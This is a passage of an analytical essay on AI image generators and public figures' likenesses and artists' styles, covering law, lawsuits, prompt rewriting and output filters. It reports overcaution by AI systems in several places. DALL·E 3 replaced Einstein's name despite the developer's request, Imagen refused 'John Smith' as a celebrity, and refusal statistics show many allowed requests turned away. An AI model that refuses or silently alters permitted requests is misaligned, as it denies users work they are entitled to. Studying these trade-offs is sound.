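A developer could accept that argument and still allow cartoons and paintings of named people by default. In *Feature Request*, tong-118, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, asked the company to judge traditional fine art of public figures separately from photorealistic images because it is much less likely to deceive anyone. An OpenAI representative called the distinction interesting and logged it, without promising a change. Under such a rule, the teacher would still get the cartoon of the senator and Lincoln. But a documentary maker could not get a realistic reconstruction of a real meeting that was never photographed, and satirists could not get images whose joke depends on looking like a photograph.

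## The case for leaving style and likeness to the law

People who take the third view think a general image tool should draw what the user asks for, much as a camera photographs whatever its owner points it at. They would apply rules later, when somebody publishes the picture, sells it or uses it to deceive. The documentary maker would get the reconstruction, and the satirist would get the realistic joke. The swindler would also get his photograph of the senator, but he would break the law by putting it in an advertisement.

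Hardly anyone holds this view without exceptions. Sexual images of children are illegal to make in many countries, whether or not anyone shares them. Much of the support also comes from people arguing about statutes and lawsuits, and only indirectly about what a chatbot should refuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposes a bill that would create a federal right over likenesses. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Stability AI, which released the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion, has told a court that users, not the company, generate the images, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability has an obvious interest in that argument, since it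 could owe damages if the court disagrees.

Scholars are less committed to this view than either group. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, a 2024 report on digital replicas, cites comments by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and colleagues, who doubted that legal rules on deepfakes could avoid conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But they favoured "thoughtful self-regulation", which sounds closer to a developer setting its own limits than to a tool that draws anything lawful.

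### Why wait until someone uses the picture

One reason to wait for the law is that artists have always learned by imitation. Apprentices copied their masters, and schools of painters shared a style. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Basu and colleagues, 2024) describes software built to recognise artists from sets of their works. It could not identify Palma il Giovane, whose paintings differ only slightly from those of other Italian Renaissance painters. If painters had owned their styles, Palma might have needed permission to paint as he did.

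The usual answer is that an apprentice needs years to learn a style, while an image model supplies it to millions of people at once. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the law may leave style unprotected partly because human imitators never created a pressing need for protection. That is a decent reason for legislators to reconsider the question, but it doesn't settle whether a company should act as if they had already changed the law.

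Supporters also object that a company can ban more than any statute could, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not companies. A law as broad as OpenAI's 2023 policy, which tried to prevent all images of public figures, would almost certainly fail in an American court. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks a remake of *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*, a comedy in which time travellers bring historical figures to the present, should not need permission to use digital replicas of those figures. Under the policy OpenAI adopted after the King complaint, an estate could stop a Sora user from making a similar comedy.

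A developer can reply that it is free to refuse requests, just as a portrait painter may turn down a commission. Nobody in this debate has shown that the law obliges a company to draw a senator. The objection to private bans is therefore about how a company ought to use its freedom, and it matters more when a few companies supply most of the tools.

The argument from context is more persuasive, at least for likenesses. The U.S. Copyright Office recommends that courts weigh several facts when deciding whether the First Amendment protects a replica, including whether the use is commercial or political, whether it is intentionally deceptive, whether the user labelled the replica, how much harm it caused, and whether the user acted in good faith. Most of those facts don't exist yet when someone asks for a picture, such as one of the senator shaking hands with the contractor.

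This argument depends on a gap between making a picture and publishing it. With Grok there was often no gap, because it could post the pictures people asked for directly on X, the social network it belongs to. A rule that took effect at publication would have covered Grok's sexualised images only once they were public. For a tool like this, checking an image before it appears is the same as checking the publication.

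### What copyright leaves free

American copyright law protects an author's expression but leaves the underlying ideas and methods free for everyone. Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction, and Congress wrote it into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act. Suppose the living painter paints a harbour at dusk in flat planes of violet. Her copyright covers that picture, including its particular arrangement of boats and light, but not the practice of painting in flat violet planes, so somebody else may paint a mountain that way.

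To prove infringement, an artist would normally have to show that a generated picture is substantially similar to a particular work of hers. A style is hard to fit into that test because it consists of habits spread over many works. An image generator can reproduce all of those habits in a landscape that doesn't closely resemble any of her paintings.

Many artists asked the Copyright Office to close this gap by protecting them against AI "outputs that imitate the artistic style of a human creator," in the words of the Office's 2024 report, quoted in The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. The Office declined and, according to the law firm Schwabe's summary, recommended that any new law on digital replicas leave out artistic style. It relied on the idea-expression distinction and noted that an artist may still have other claims, for example if an imitator copies protected parts of a work or misleads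 buyers about who made it.

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on training AI models, gives style more weight. Developers who train on copyrighted works without a licence usually rely on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors, including how much of a work was copied and how the copying affects the market for it. The report says that training generally uses whole works, which ordinarily counts against fair use, though less so if the purpose is sufficiently new. It also says that copying creative works such as art is less likely to be fair use than copying factual ones.

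On the market factor, the Office thinks a large volume of AI-made work could dilute demand for the human work a model learned from. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler quotes the Office as saying that "stylistic imitation made possible by its use in training may impact the creator's market," even when the output isn't substantially similar to any particular work. According to National Law Review, the Office took this view while accepting that copyright does not protect style.

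Those two positions are compatible. One landscape in the painter's style would not infringe her copyright, but thousands of them could help her show that the developer should have paid to train on her pictures. That would do more to address Karla Ortiz's complaint about training than a living-artist rule does. But courts do not have to follow the Office, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that the Office's statements on dilution and imitation appear in neither controlling case law nor the Copyright Act.

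The 2025 report also gives developers a legal reason to keep some safeguards. The Office thinks the fair use defence is stronger when a developer effectively prevents a model from reproducing works it was trained on. A company guided only by copyright law might therefore still filter its images for copies of protected works, but it could allow imitations of style.

### The artists' lawsuit

Ortiz is also a plaintiff in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. She is suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway alongside the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists. The original complaint, filed in January 2023, objected to works that the systems produced "in the style of" the artists. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, the complaint also included claims under the right of publicity, which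 protects a person's identity. Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that the artists argued that every output infringed their copyrights.

IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original claims in October 2023 but let the artists amend them. In August 2024 he allowed the central copyright claims to proceed. He found it plausible that the model is an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in some form, but he left the factual question of whether it does for later.

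The surviving case is mostly about copying. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) lists copyright claims against all four companies and claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false endorsement. The Lanham Act claims, which come closest to the living-artist rule, rest partly on a list of thousands of artists' names that Midjourney's chief executive circulated as styles its model could produce. A company that advertises its product with a painter's name may be liable for using the name, even if the painter has no right to the style.

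No court has decided the main questions. In September 2026 the judge moved the hearing on them to 29 September 2027 and said he did not expect to grant "any further continuances." He has set no trial date. Even if the artists won completely, the ruling might not create a legal right in style, because they could win by proving that the companies copied their pictures during training.

Stability AI and Midjourney are also defending other copyright suits, partly by arguing that users are responsible for the images. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, says Stable Diffusion's training data included about 104,000 of its pictures. Stability replies that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027. In a separate suit by film and television companies, Midjourney argues that it isn't liable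 for contributing to infringement because there is no evidence that it encouraged users to infringe (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026).

Both companies rely on *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court made intent central to whether an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy. If judges apply the decision to image generators in the same way, users will bear more of the legal responsibility. Supporters of the third view would welcome that in principle, but a painter would then have to find and sue users who may have little money.

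### What the law protects in a face

Public figures have more legal protection for their likeness than artists have for their style. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their identity, particularly commercial ones. The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman told the Copyright Office there is broad agreement that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect someone who uses another person's identity without permission to advertise an unrelated product.

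LeBron James, the basketball player, is testing that kind of protection. On 17 November 2026 he sued PlayVision and its two founders over an advertisement for Bron, their sports-betting research app. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) reports his allegation that the advertisement showed an AI-generated figure with his tattoos and voice, wearing his number 23 jersey with "Bron" on it and scrolling through the app in a locker room. James wants damages, the money the defendants earned and an order against further use of his name. These are still allegations. His claim doesn't depend on which AI tool made the figure or whether that tool should have refused.

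Google enforces a similar rule on its advertising network. In November 2026 it added a note that advertisers may not impersonate public figures with AI, even if they disclose its use. *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that the note only clarified an existing policy and did not change enforcement. Google's own image tools have drawn realistic pictures of public figures. The company can allow a picture in one product and reject it as an advertisement in another because its advertising staff can see what the advertiser is selling. Of all private rules, this is the kind that supporters of the third view can accept most easily.

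Outside advertising, the law is much less certain. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with his drawing of the Three Stooges. The court accepted that fame "invites creative comment" but found that his realistic drawing added too little to the comedians' likenesses. By that reasoning, a mug with a caricature of the senator is legally safer than one with a realistic portrait. Courts elsewhere use different tests. The U.S. Copyright Office counts at least five, which have produced "conflicting outcomes in cases with similar facts," and quotes one scholar who called this body of law a "dumpster fire." A user who wants to stay within the law may be unable to tell what it allows.

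The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) recommends that Congress pass a national law protecting everyone, famous or not, against the "knowing distribution" of unauthorised digital replicas. A user who made a picture of the senator and kept it private would not have distributed it. The Office also wanted states to remain free to offer stronger protection.

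The main bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Online platforms would have to remove AI-generated deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that some senators on the committee had worries about free speech but thought they could resolve them before a full vote.

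On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor, but Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it (*Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, Raw Story, 2026, citing Politico). The EFF had also campaigned against the bill. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, objects that it would add "another layer of internet censorship" without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. So some people who want the law to deal with these pictures oppose this bill, and for now the right to control one's likeness depends largely on state law.

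The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Its criminal provisions cover publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so they may not apply to a developer whose model only produces one.

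The EU AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, a duty that Krabacher (2025) contrasts with the American debate. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Plainly satirical or artistic works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, and people using AI for private amusement are exempt. A labelled picture of the senator at an invented meeting could therefore satisfy the EU rule, but Google would reject it if an advertiser used it to impersonate the senator.

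In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a bill closer to the consent view. It would amend copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, with an exception for satire and parody. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. Like the American bill, it concerned imitations shared with the public. A developer following the law would still have to work out which country's law applies to a picture that people can see everywhere.

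### Election deepfakes in court

American courts have shown that free speech protections greatly limit rules about depicting politicians. In 2024 California enacted a law against knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, such as a realistic fake of a candidate. The law allowed satire if it was labeled. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the state.

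Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, blocked most of the law that October. He wrote that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." The required label was part of the problem, because its text was so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. Mendez also thought people with damaged reputations could already use other laws, such as defamation law. He struck the law down in August 2025. He also rejected a companion law, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

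In January 2025 a federal judge refused an early request to block Minnesota's law, which makes some election deepfakes a crime, but she did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment. She found that the law probably didn't cover Kohls's videos because he labelled them as parody, and that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long.

Both sides can cite the California rulings. If a judge finds that a state may not ban these pictures even just before an election, a supporter of the third view can ask why a software company should refuse to generate them. An opponent can answer that the company should refuse because the state can't act. Defamation law is a weak substitute for a ban, because the senator would have to prove that the publisher knew the picture gave a false impression or recklessly ignored that possibility, and probably wouldn't get a verdict until long after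 the vote.

Opponents of leaving likeness to the law have the better argument when the picture is a realistic fake and the election is close. But the judge's objection to overly broad restrictions applies to companies as well. A developer that refuses every picture of a candidate also blocks the parody that the court was protecting, and the user can't appeal the refusal to a judge.

### Slow and expensive lawsuits

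Artists and performers object that a right to sue is worth little to someone who can't afford a lawyer. James can afford one, but the advertisement had already drawn about a million views on X within a day, according to EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026). The artists in *Andersen* will have waited more than four and a half years for their main hearing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI copyright suits, calls the case relatively slow. The artists requested some of the delay themselves, including both extensions in 2026, but few freelance illustrators could keep a case going that long alone.

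Supporters reply that legislators can make lawsuits cheaper. The U.S. Copyright Office recommends special damages for people who can't prove a financial loss or afford a lawyer. Copyright law already does this in part by letting some winners collect fixed damages and legal fees. Rothman also argued for fixed damages in likeness law, with ordinary people in mind. Removal deadlines, such as the Take It Down Act's 48 hours, help too because victims don't have to wait for a judgment.

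People can also sue together. *Judge Considers Anthropic Copyright Deal Today* (Soni, 2025) reported on a $1.5 billion settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic in a case over pirated books. Lawyers have since brought class actions for independent musicians, according to *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026). These suits show that individual creators can challenge large companies, but they concern the material developers copied, not the styles their models imitate.

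The reply is fairly good for likenesses. Cheaper claims and quick removal would help the senator and many private people, though neither can undo the first day's views. The reply mostly fails for styles, because lower court costs don't help the painter if she has no claim to bring. American copyright law gives her none when someone sells a new landscape in her manner without copying any of her pictures or using her name.

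## Rewriting the request instead of refusing it

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the courts can rewrite a request instead of refusing it or fulfilling it as written. The system can remove a senator's name, a painter's name or both from the prompt and pass the rest to the image model. The user still gets a picture, but the model never receives the name that would have led it to reproduce the face or the style.

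### How DALL·E 3 replaced names

GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrote each request for DALL·E 3 using standing instructions from OpenAI. It replaced a public figure's name with a general description and left most of the scene alone. In one example that OpenAI published, it changed Kim Jong-un to "a political leader" but kept the beach and the ukulele from the request. In another, "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey", still racing in the Kentucky Derby. The user could still get a funny picture of a basketball player on a racehorse, which a refusal would have prevented.

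OpenAI used these examples to illustrate a failure, though, in the early version of the model, which sometimes drew a public figure anyway. In another example, GPT-4 removed Nelson Mandela's name but kept his age, race, occupation and reputation, a combination that fits few other people.

The launch version also relied on refusals and blocks, which stopped most of the 500 difficult requests from the early trial that OpenAI used to test it. ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image system blocked another 29.0%. A little over a third ended in a picture without a public figure, but OpenAI did not report how many of those depended on a rewrite.

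### A test on fifty fictional characters

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of rewriting as a safeguard. The test used 50 famous fictional characters, including Batman, Pikachu and Elsa, rather than real people. Because the researchers had limited access to OpenAI's system, they imitated it. They had GPT-4 rewrite requests using an adapted version of instructions that other people had extracted from DALL·E 3, then sent the rewritten requests to open-weight models, mainly Playground v2.5.

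The researchers needed two measures, because a system that returned the same harmless picture every time would never draw Batman but would be useless. Their first measure, DETECT, counts the characters that come out recognisable:

DETECT = Σ d(C, I)

C is one of the 50 characters and I is the image made for that character. The value of d is 1 if GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, recognises the character in the image, and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all 50 characters, and a lower score is better because it means GPT-4V recognised fewer of them. On a sample of 200 images, GPT-4V agreed with the majority verdict of six of the researchers 82.5% of the time.

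The other measure, CONS, estimates how well the picture fits what the user wanted:

CONS = (1/50) × Σ c(s(C), I)

Here s(C) is a short, general description of the character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and c is the probability that another vision model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows s(C). The researchers treat an average c of about 0.75 as high and about 0.33 as low.

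With no safeguard, Playground v2.5 drew recognisable versions of about 60% of the characters when the request named them. When the request was a 60-word description without the name, it drew about 48% from the descriptions the researchers ranked as closest to each character's name, and 32% from the lowest-ranked ones. A blocklist of names would have caught none of these descriptions.

The researchers also tested negative prompts, which are separate texts listing what the image should not contain. At each step of generation, a diffusion model computes one prediction from the request and another from the negative prompt, then moves the image towards the request and away from the negative prompt. The table gives averages over three runs in which the original request was the character's name.

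| Safeguard | Characters recognised, out of 50 (DETECT) | Fit with the user's intent (CONS) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt only (name and ten associated keywords) | 20.67 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting only | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, with the name as a negative prompt | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, with the name and ten associated keywords as a negative prompt | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone cut the number of recognisable characters by about half, but more than a quarter of the 50 still appeared. Adding the full negative prompt brought that down to about 9%. The negative prompt did much less when the name was still in the request, so the two methods work best together. The combination left 1.67 to 4.67 of the 50 characters on three other image models, but was less effective on a video model, where 11.33 remained.

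The negative prompt has to be specific. When He and colleagues used only the phrase "copyrighted character", it worked no better than rewriting alone. The developer therefore has to work out which character the user has in mind, even when the request doesn't name one. The researchers assumed in their main tests that a developer could do this, and checked the assumption separately. A language model sorted 400 requests with about 95% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary ones. A developer with a detector that good could refuse the requests it flags, but rewriting them still gives the user a picture.

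How useful that picture is depends on why the user wanted the character. CONS gives full credit for any cartoon mouse, and by the same standard it would give full credit for any politician in place of the senator. That standard is reasonable when the user needs a generic politician for a slide, but far too lenient when the request is for satire, because a joke about a particular senator doesn't work with a picture of someone else.

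Later work reduced the remaining failures. In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) had a language model write 20 versions of each cleaned-up request, made an image from each, and returned only the most typical image, the one with the smallest average distance from the other 19. On Playground v2.5, the number of recognised characters fell from 6.7 to 3.3 out of 50 when the request named the character, and from 1.3 to zero when it only described the character. But the method makes 20 images for every one it returns, and Chiba-Okabe and Su found signs that the result follows the details of the request less closely.

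### Why the likeness can survive, and whether faces and styles behave the same way

He and colleagues compared failed and successful rewrites by checking them for the five words that most often appeared beside each character's name in a large set of image captions. Failed rewrites contained 0.667 of those words on average and successful ones 0.387. When GPT-4 rewrote a request for Mario, it dropped his name but kept the clothes and features by which most people know him. The image model had learned those features from the same captions as the name, so it could still generate him. A rewriter that stays faithful to the user's request will tend to keep the details that identify the character.

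Real faces should be less of a problem. Designers make cartoon characters recognisable from a few bold features, but an ordinary description of a face fits thousands of people. Image models also seem to tie famous faces closely to names. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on the names of 1,269 public figures and on invented names that looked similar. "Jodie Foster" produced her face, while "Jolie Fuster" produced faces of people who don't exist. If the likeness depends that heavily on the name, removing the name from a request should remove most of the likeness.

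A test by Sony AI is consistent with this. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models and found that they produced recognisable celebrities far less often than recognisable fictional characters or company logos, although they refused few of the celebrity requests. The researchers' automatic detector made many mistakes, so part of the difference may come from missed faces.

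The exceptions are people whom a description can identify, for example by a unique office. To avoid this, the instructions that He and colleagues adapted have the rewriter replace prominent titles with vaguer words, such as "politician" for "president". That probably works for the senator, but it works less well for someone whose clothing or most famous moment is as distinctive as a cartoon costume.

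Styles look like the hardest case, although He and colleagues did not test them. OpenAI said in its system card that ChatGPT would refuse requests for a living artist's style. But under the extracted instructions, GPT-4 should instead replace the name of any artist who worked after a cut-off date with three adjectives for the style, an art movement or era, and the artist's main medium. For the painter who paints harbours in flat planes of violet, this would produce a short description of her manner, meant to preserve the look she doesn't want other people to copy.

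The result would resemble her work more closely if the model had learned her style well. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) notes that models can imitate a well-known style from either a description or the artist's name, but that neither works for artists who are poorly represented in the training data. A faithful rewrite therefore gives the least protection to artists whose styles the model has learned best. A developer could protect the painter much better by telling the rewriter to drop the style completely, but that would be close to a refusal for someone who asked mainly for the style.

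### What rewriting costs the user

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that automatic rewriting could change the meaning of a request or go against the user's preferences. In one of its examples, GPT-4 added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a request for tiny potato kings ruling over a potato kingdom. GPT-4 had instructions to vary the people it described, but the requested scene had no people in it.

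Removing names can do more damage. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why does the image generating API with DALL-E3 censor and replace names?*, a developer described trying to make a profile picture of Albert Einstein through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. The rewriter changed "Albert Einstein" to "scientist", even though the developer had asked it not to alter the request. The developer called the result "completely useless" and expected to drop the project if OpenAI didn't change the rule. Einstein died in 1955 and a profile picture of him is unlikely to deceive anyone, so a refusal would have been just as wrong as the rewrite, though more obvious to the user.

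*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,893 people tried to recreate a target picture in at least ten attempts. Some used the older DALL·E 2, some used DALL·E 3 with GPT-4's usual rewriting, and some used DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction that suppressed most of the rewriting. The participants didn't know that a system might change their words. Without rewriting, people using DALL·E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL·E 2, and rewriting erased 58% of that gain. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning of people's prompts.

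The gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The targets were stock pictures such as architectural photographs, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing a name from a prompt. It is still good evidence that rewriting harms people who have broken no rule and know exactly what they want.

Some developers think better rewriters solve this. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a recent open model, describes a rewriter that reasons about what the user means before changing anything, and claims that this kind of rewriting "can only help and never hurt." That may be nearly true for vague requests, but it can't be true of every request, because the same rewriter also removes part of what the user asked for when a request breaks policy.

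Other methods are meant to limit the changes. The system in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) uses a rewritten request only if it passes another safety check. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that checks both the text and the generated image, and leaves the request alone if both are safe. This second method would have left the potato kings request unchanged, but it would not have helped with Einstein as long as the rule covered every real person.

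### The thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's newer approach makes rewriting part of the model's reasoning. The company trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, using a method it calls "safe completions" and also uses for text answers.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a test on 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the images broke policy in standard mode and 6.7% did in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to the model's training in safe transformation. It ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because a single run produced too few violations to study.

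The fall of more than two-thirds comes from a test that covered every kind of content OpenAI tracks, including violence and sex, and the card gives no separate result for likenesses or artists' styles. Thinking mode's advantage also nearly disappeared after OpenAI's checks were applied, with 99.1% of outputs safe in the standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. This was partly because the checks caught a smaller share of the violations in thinking mode.

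The main gain may therefore go to users, who get a safe picture when the standard mode would have produced a forbidden one that the checks would have blocked. OpenAI did not measure whether people found the substitutes useful, which He and colleagues tried to do with CONS. It has since replaced the model twice, with Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November.

### Should users be told?

People who used DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT could easily miss that it had changed their request. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril tested three generators for the research group AlgorithmWatch before the 2024 European elections, using the names of German candidates. The API, unlike the regular interface, showed that DALL·E 3 had turned a request for Hannah Neumann giving a speech into "A blonde female politician is giving a speech". Critics call such hidden editing "shadow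 prompting" and object that users can't correct a change they don't know about.

Software developers could see more of the rewriting but had little control over it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a documentation page for its cloud service, explains that the service returned the rewritten text with each DALL·E 3 image. Customers could not switch the rewriting off or edit its instructions. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026.

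Shape of AI's *prompt transparency*, part of a guide to designing AI products, argues that people who can see how a system produced a result can watch for bias and write better requests. The case against this transparency is mostly about convenience. *Two Examples of Features* (2025), a blog post, points out that ChatGPT already has plenty of settings, and that a "Don't modify this prompt" option would add clutter and confuse people who had never heard of prompt rewriting. That is a reasonable argument against another setting, but a weak one against a single line under the picture explaining that the system left out a real person's name.

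A refusal gives people who are probing for gaps in the rules at least as much information as such a notice would, and DALL·E 3's API returned the whole rewritten text. A developer who is still worried about helping these users could keep the notice brief and not identify which words triggered the change.

Scale is another reason to tell people when their requests have been rewritten. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week, so rewriting one request in a hundred would alter about 40 million pictures a week.

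Rewriting a request without telling the user is most harmful when the request names someone the user wouldn't recognise. Kayser-Bril showed some of the candidates the pictures from his tests, and they were relieved that the tools had not made realistic deepfakes of them. One, Svenja Hahn, joked that she had to ask herself how many Svenja Hahns there were. A user who has never seen Hahn could easily publish a picture of one of those invented women as her, so a rewrite meant to protect her could lead to her being misrepresented.

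## What refusals and output checks catch, and what they wrongly block

A developer who doesn't rewrite the user's prompt can still block a request with a prompt check or an output check. A prompt check can distinguish a request for a cartoon of a senator from one for a fake photograph meant for an investment advertisement, but it can't determine what the image model will draw. An output check can block an image of a senator the user didn't ask for, if it recognises the senator, but the image may not show how the user plans to use it.

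Developers use both refusals and output checks because the two tend to fail on different requests. The two aren't strictly separate. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI trained the model that inspects finished pictures to also reason about the intent behind the prompt.

Either check can also block something harmless. Google Cloud lists separate error codes for its celebrity filter, one for the prompt and one for the image, so an outside developer can tell which check stopped a request. On Google's developer forum, mkcoder reported in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity* that the system had refused to draw a close-up of a determined man named John Smith in a sharp suit. The error code was for a celebrity in the prompt. Thousands of men have that name, and the filter had no face to compare. It's a single anecdote, but any check that works from names will be prone to this mistake.

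### DALL·E 3 and the figures nobody named

In 2023, OpenAI found that checking prompts wasn't enough to stop DALL·E 3 from producing images of public figures. Some of the prompts that produced them in the early trial named nobody, so a blocklist couldn't catch them.

OpenAI then added safeguards and compared the early and launch versions on 500 machine-written requests for public figures. A classifier detected faces in the images, GPT-4 identified them, and people reviewed the labels. The early version drew public figures in 2.5% of its images, and the launch version drew none. Zero failures in 500 requests is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

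The chat model refused 33.8% of the 500 difficult requests from real users. The image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%, or about 44% of the requests that the chat model had let through. About 0.7% of the 500 requests still ended in a picture of a public figure. Only about 37% of the requests produced a picture that a user would have received, and nearly 2% of those pictures showed a public figure.

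OpenAI didn't report how many of the refusals were mistakes, and a system that refused every request would have scored zero, the best possible score on this test. OpenAI's policy at the time was to prevent all images of public figures, so a refusal was correct whenever the picture would have shown one. But many of the users' requests didn't clearly ask for a public figure, and some might have produced a picture of a stranger.

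### Recognising the person in the picture

Checking outputs for likenesses is harder than checking them for nudity, because the check must recognise thousands of particular people. *VLMs Need Words* (2026), a study of vision-language models (which take in both pictures and text), includes a small test of InternVL3.5, an open-weight family. One version recognised Barack Obama in all four pictures of him, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, and J-Hope, a singer in the band BTS, in none, giving him four different wrong names. An output check built on this model would probably stop pictures of Obama but miss many other celebrities.

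Other vision models make the opposite mistake. Hoag and colleagues compared 14 open-weight models before choosing a detector for their audit, using 14,809 labelled pictures of celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. The best model classified 67.7% of them correctly, while a model that always answered "no" would have scored 53.5%. The best model's accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) imply that it caught about 86% of the pictures it should have flagged and wrongly flagged almost half of the rest. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the labellers looked for one particular person, character or logo in each picture, while the model reported any it found.

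Lookalikes are especially difficult. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) describes a test on five characters, including Batman and Super Mario, with 200 pictures per character, many of them only lookalikes. Claude 3.5, an older Anthropic model, caught every genuine case, but 36% to 58% of the pictures it flagged were lookalikes, depending on the character. That is about the same share as if it had flagged every picture. Showing it some examples first improved its precision for all five characters, though the gain was tiny for Iron Man and Superman.

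These are open-weight or older models, and the checks that OpenAI and Google run may be much better. OpenAI's system cards contain no separate score for how well its output check recognises public figures. The weakness would matter most for ordinary people who resemble someone famous, such as a man who looks like the senator and could have trouble getting a portrait of himself.

Output checks can also miss small details. When OpenAI was developing DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual imagery, it collected 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offending area. The first version caught one. After OpenAI improved the training and had the classifier examine three crops of each picture, it caught 50. Output checks probably have similar trouble with a recognisable face at the back of a crowd.

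### The cost of one more layer

In 2025 OpenAI tested 4o image generation with and without the chat model's refusals, keeping the prompt check and the output check in place both times. Comparing the results shows how much more the system catches, and how much more it wrongly blocks, when the chat model can also refuse.

| Test requests | Chat model may refuse? | Share without a forbidden image | Share of allowed requests served |
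|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | No | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| From human testers | Yes | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Machine-written | No | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Machine-written | Yes | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Realistic | No | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Realistic | Yes | 93.2% | 99.3% |

The human testers were red teamers, recruited by OpenAI to try to defeat the safeguards. On their requests, the chat refusals prevented about 16 forbidden images per thousand, cutting the failures by roughly a third, but increased the number of allowed requests wrongly turned away from 59 to 144 per thousand. On realistic requests, the refusals prevented about three forbidden images per thousand and wrongly turned away about three more allowed requests per thousand.

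The difference exists because red teamers write requests close to the boundary of the rules, so even their allowed requests look like forbidden ones. Most ordinary requests, such as a birthday card with a dog on it, are far from that boundary.

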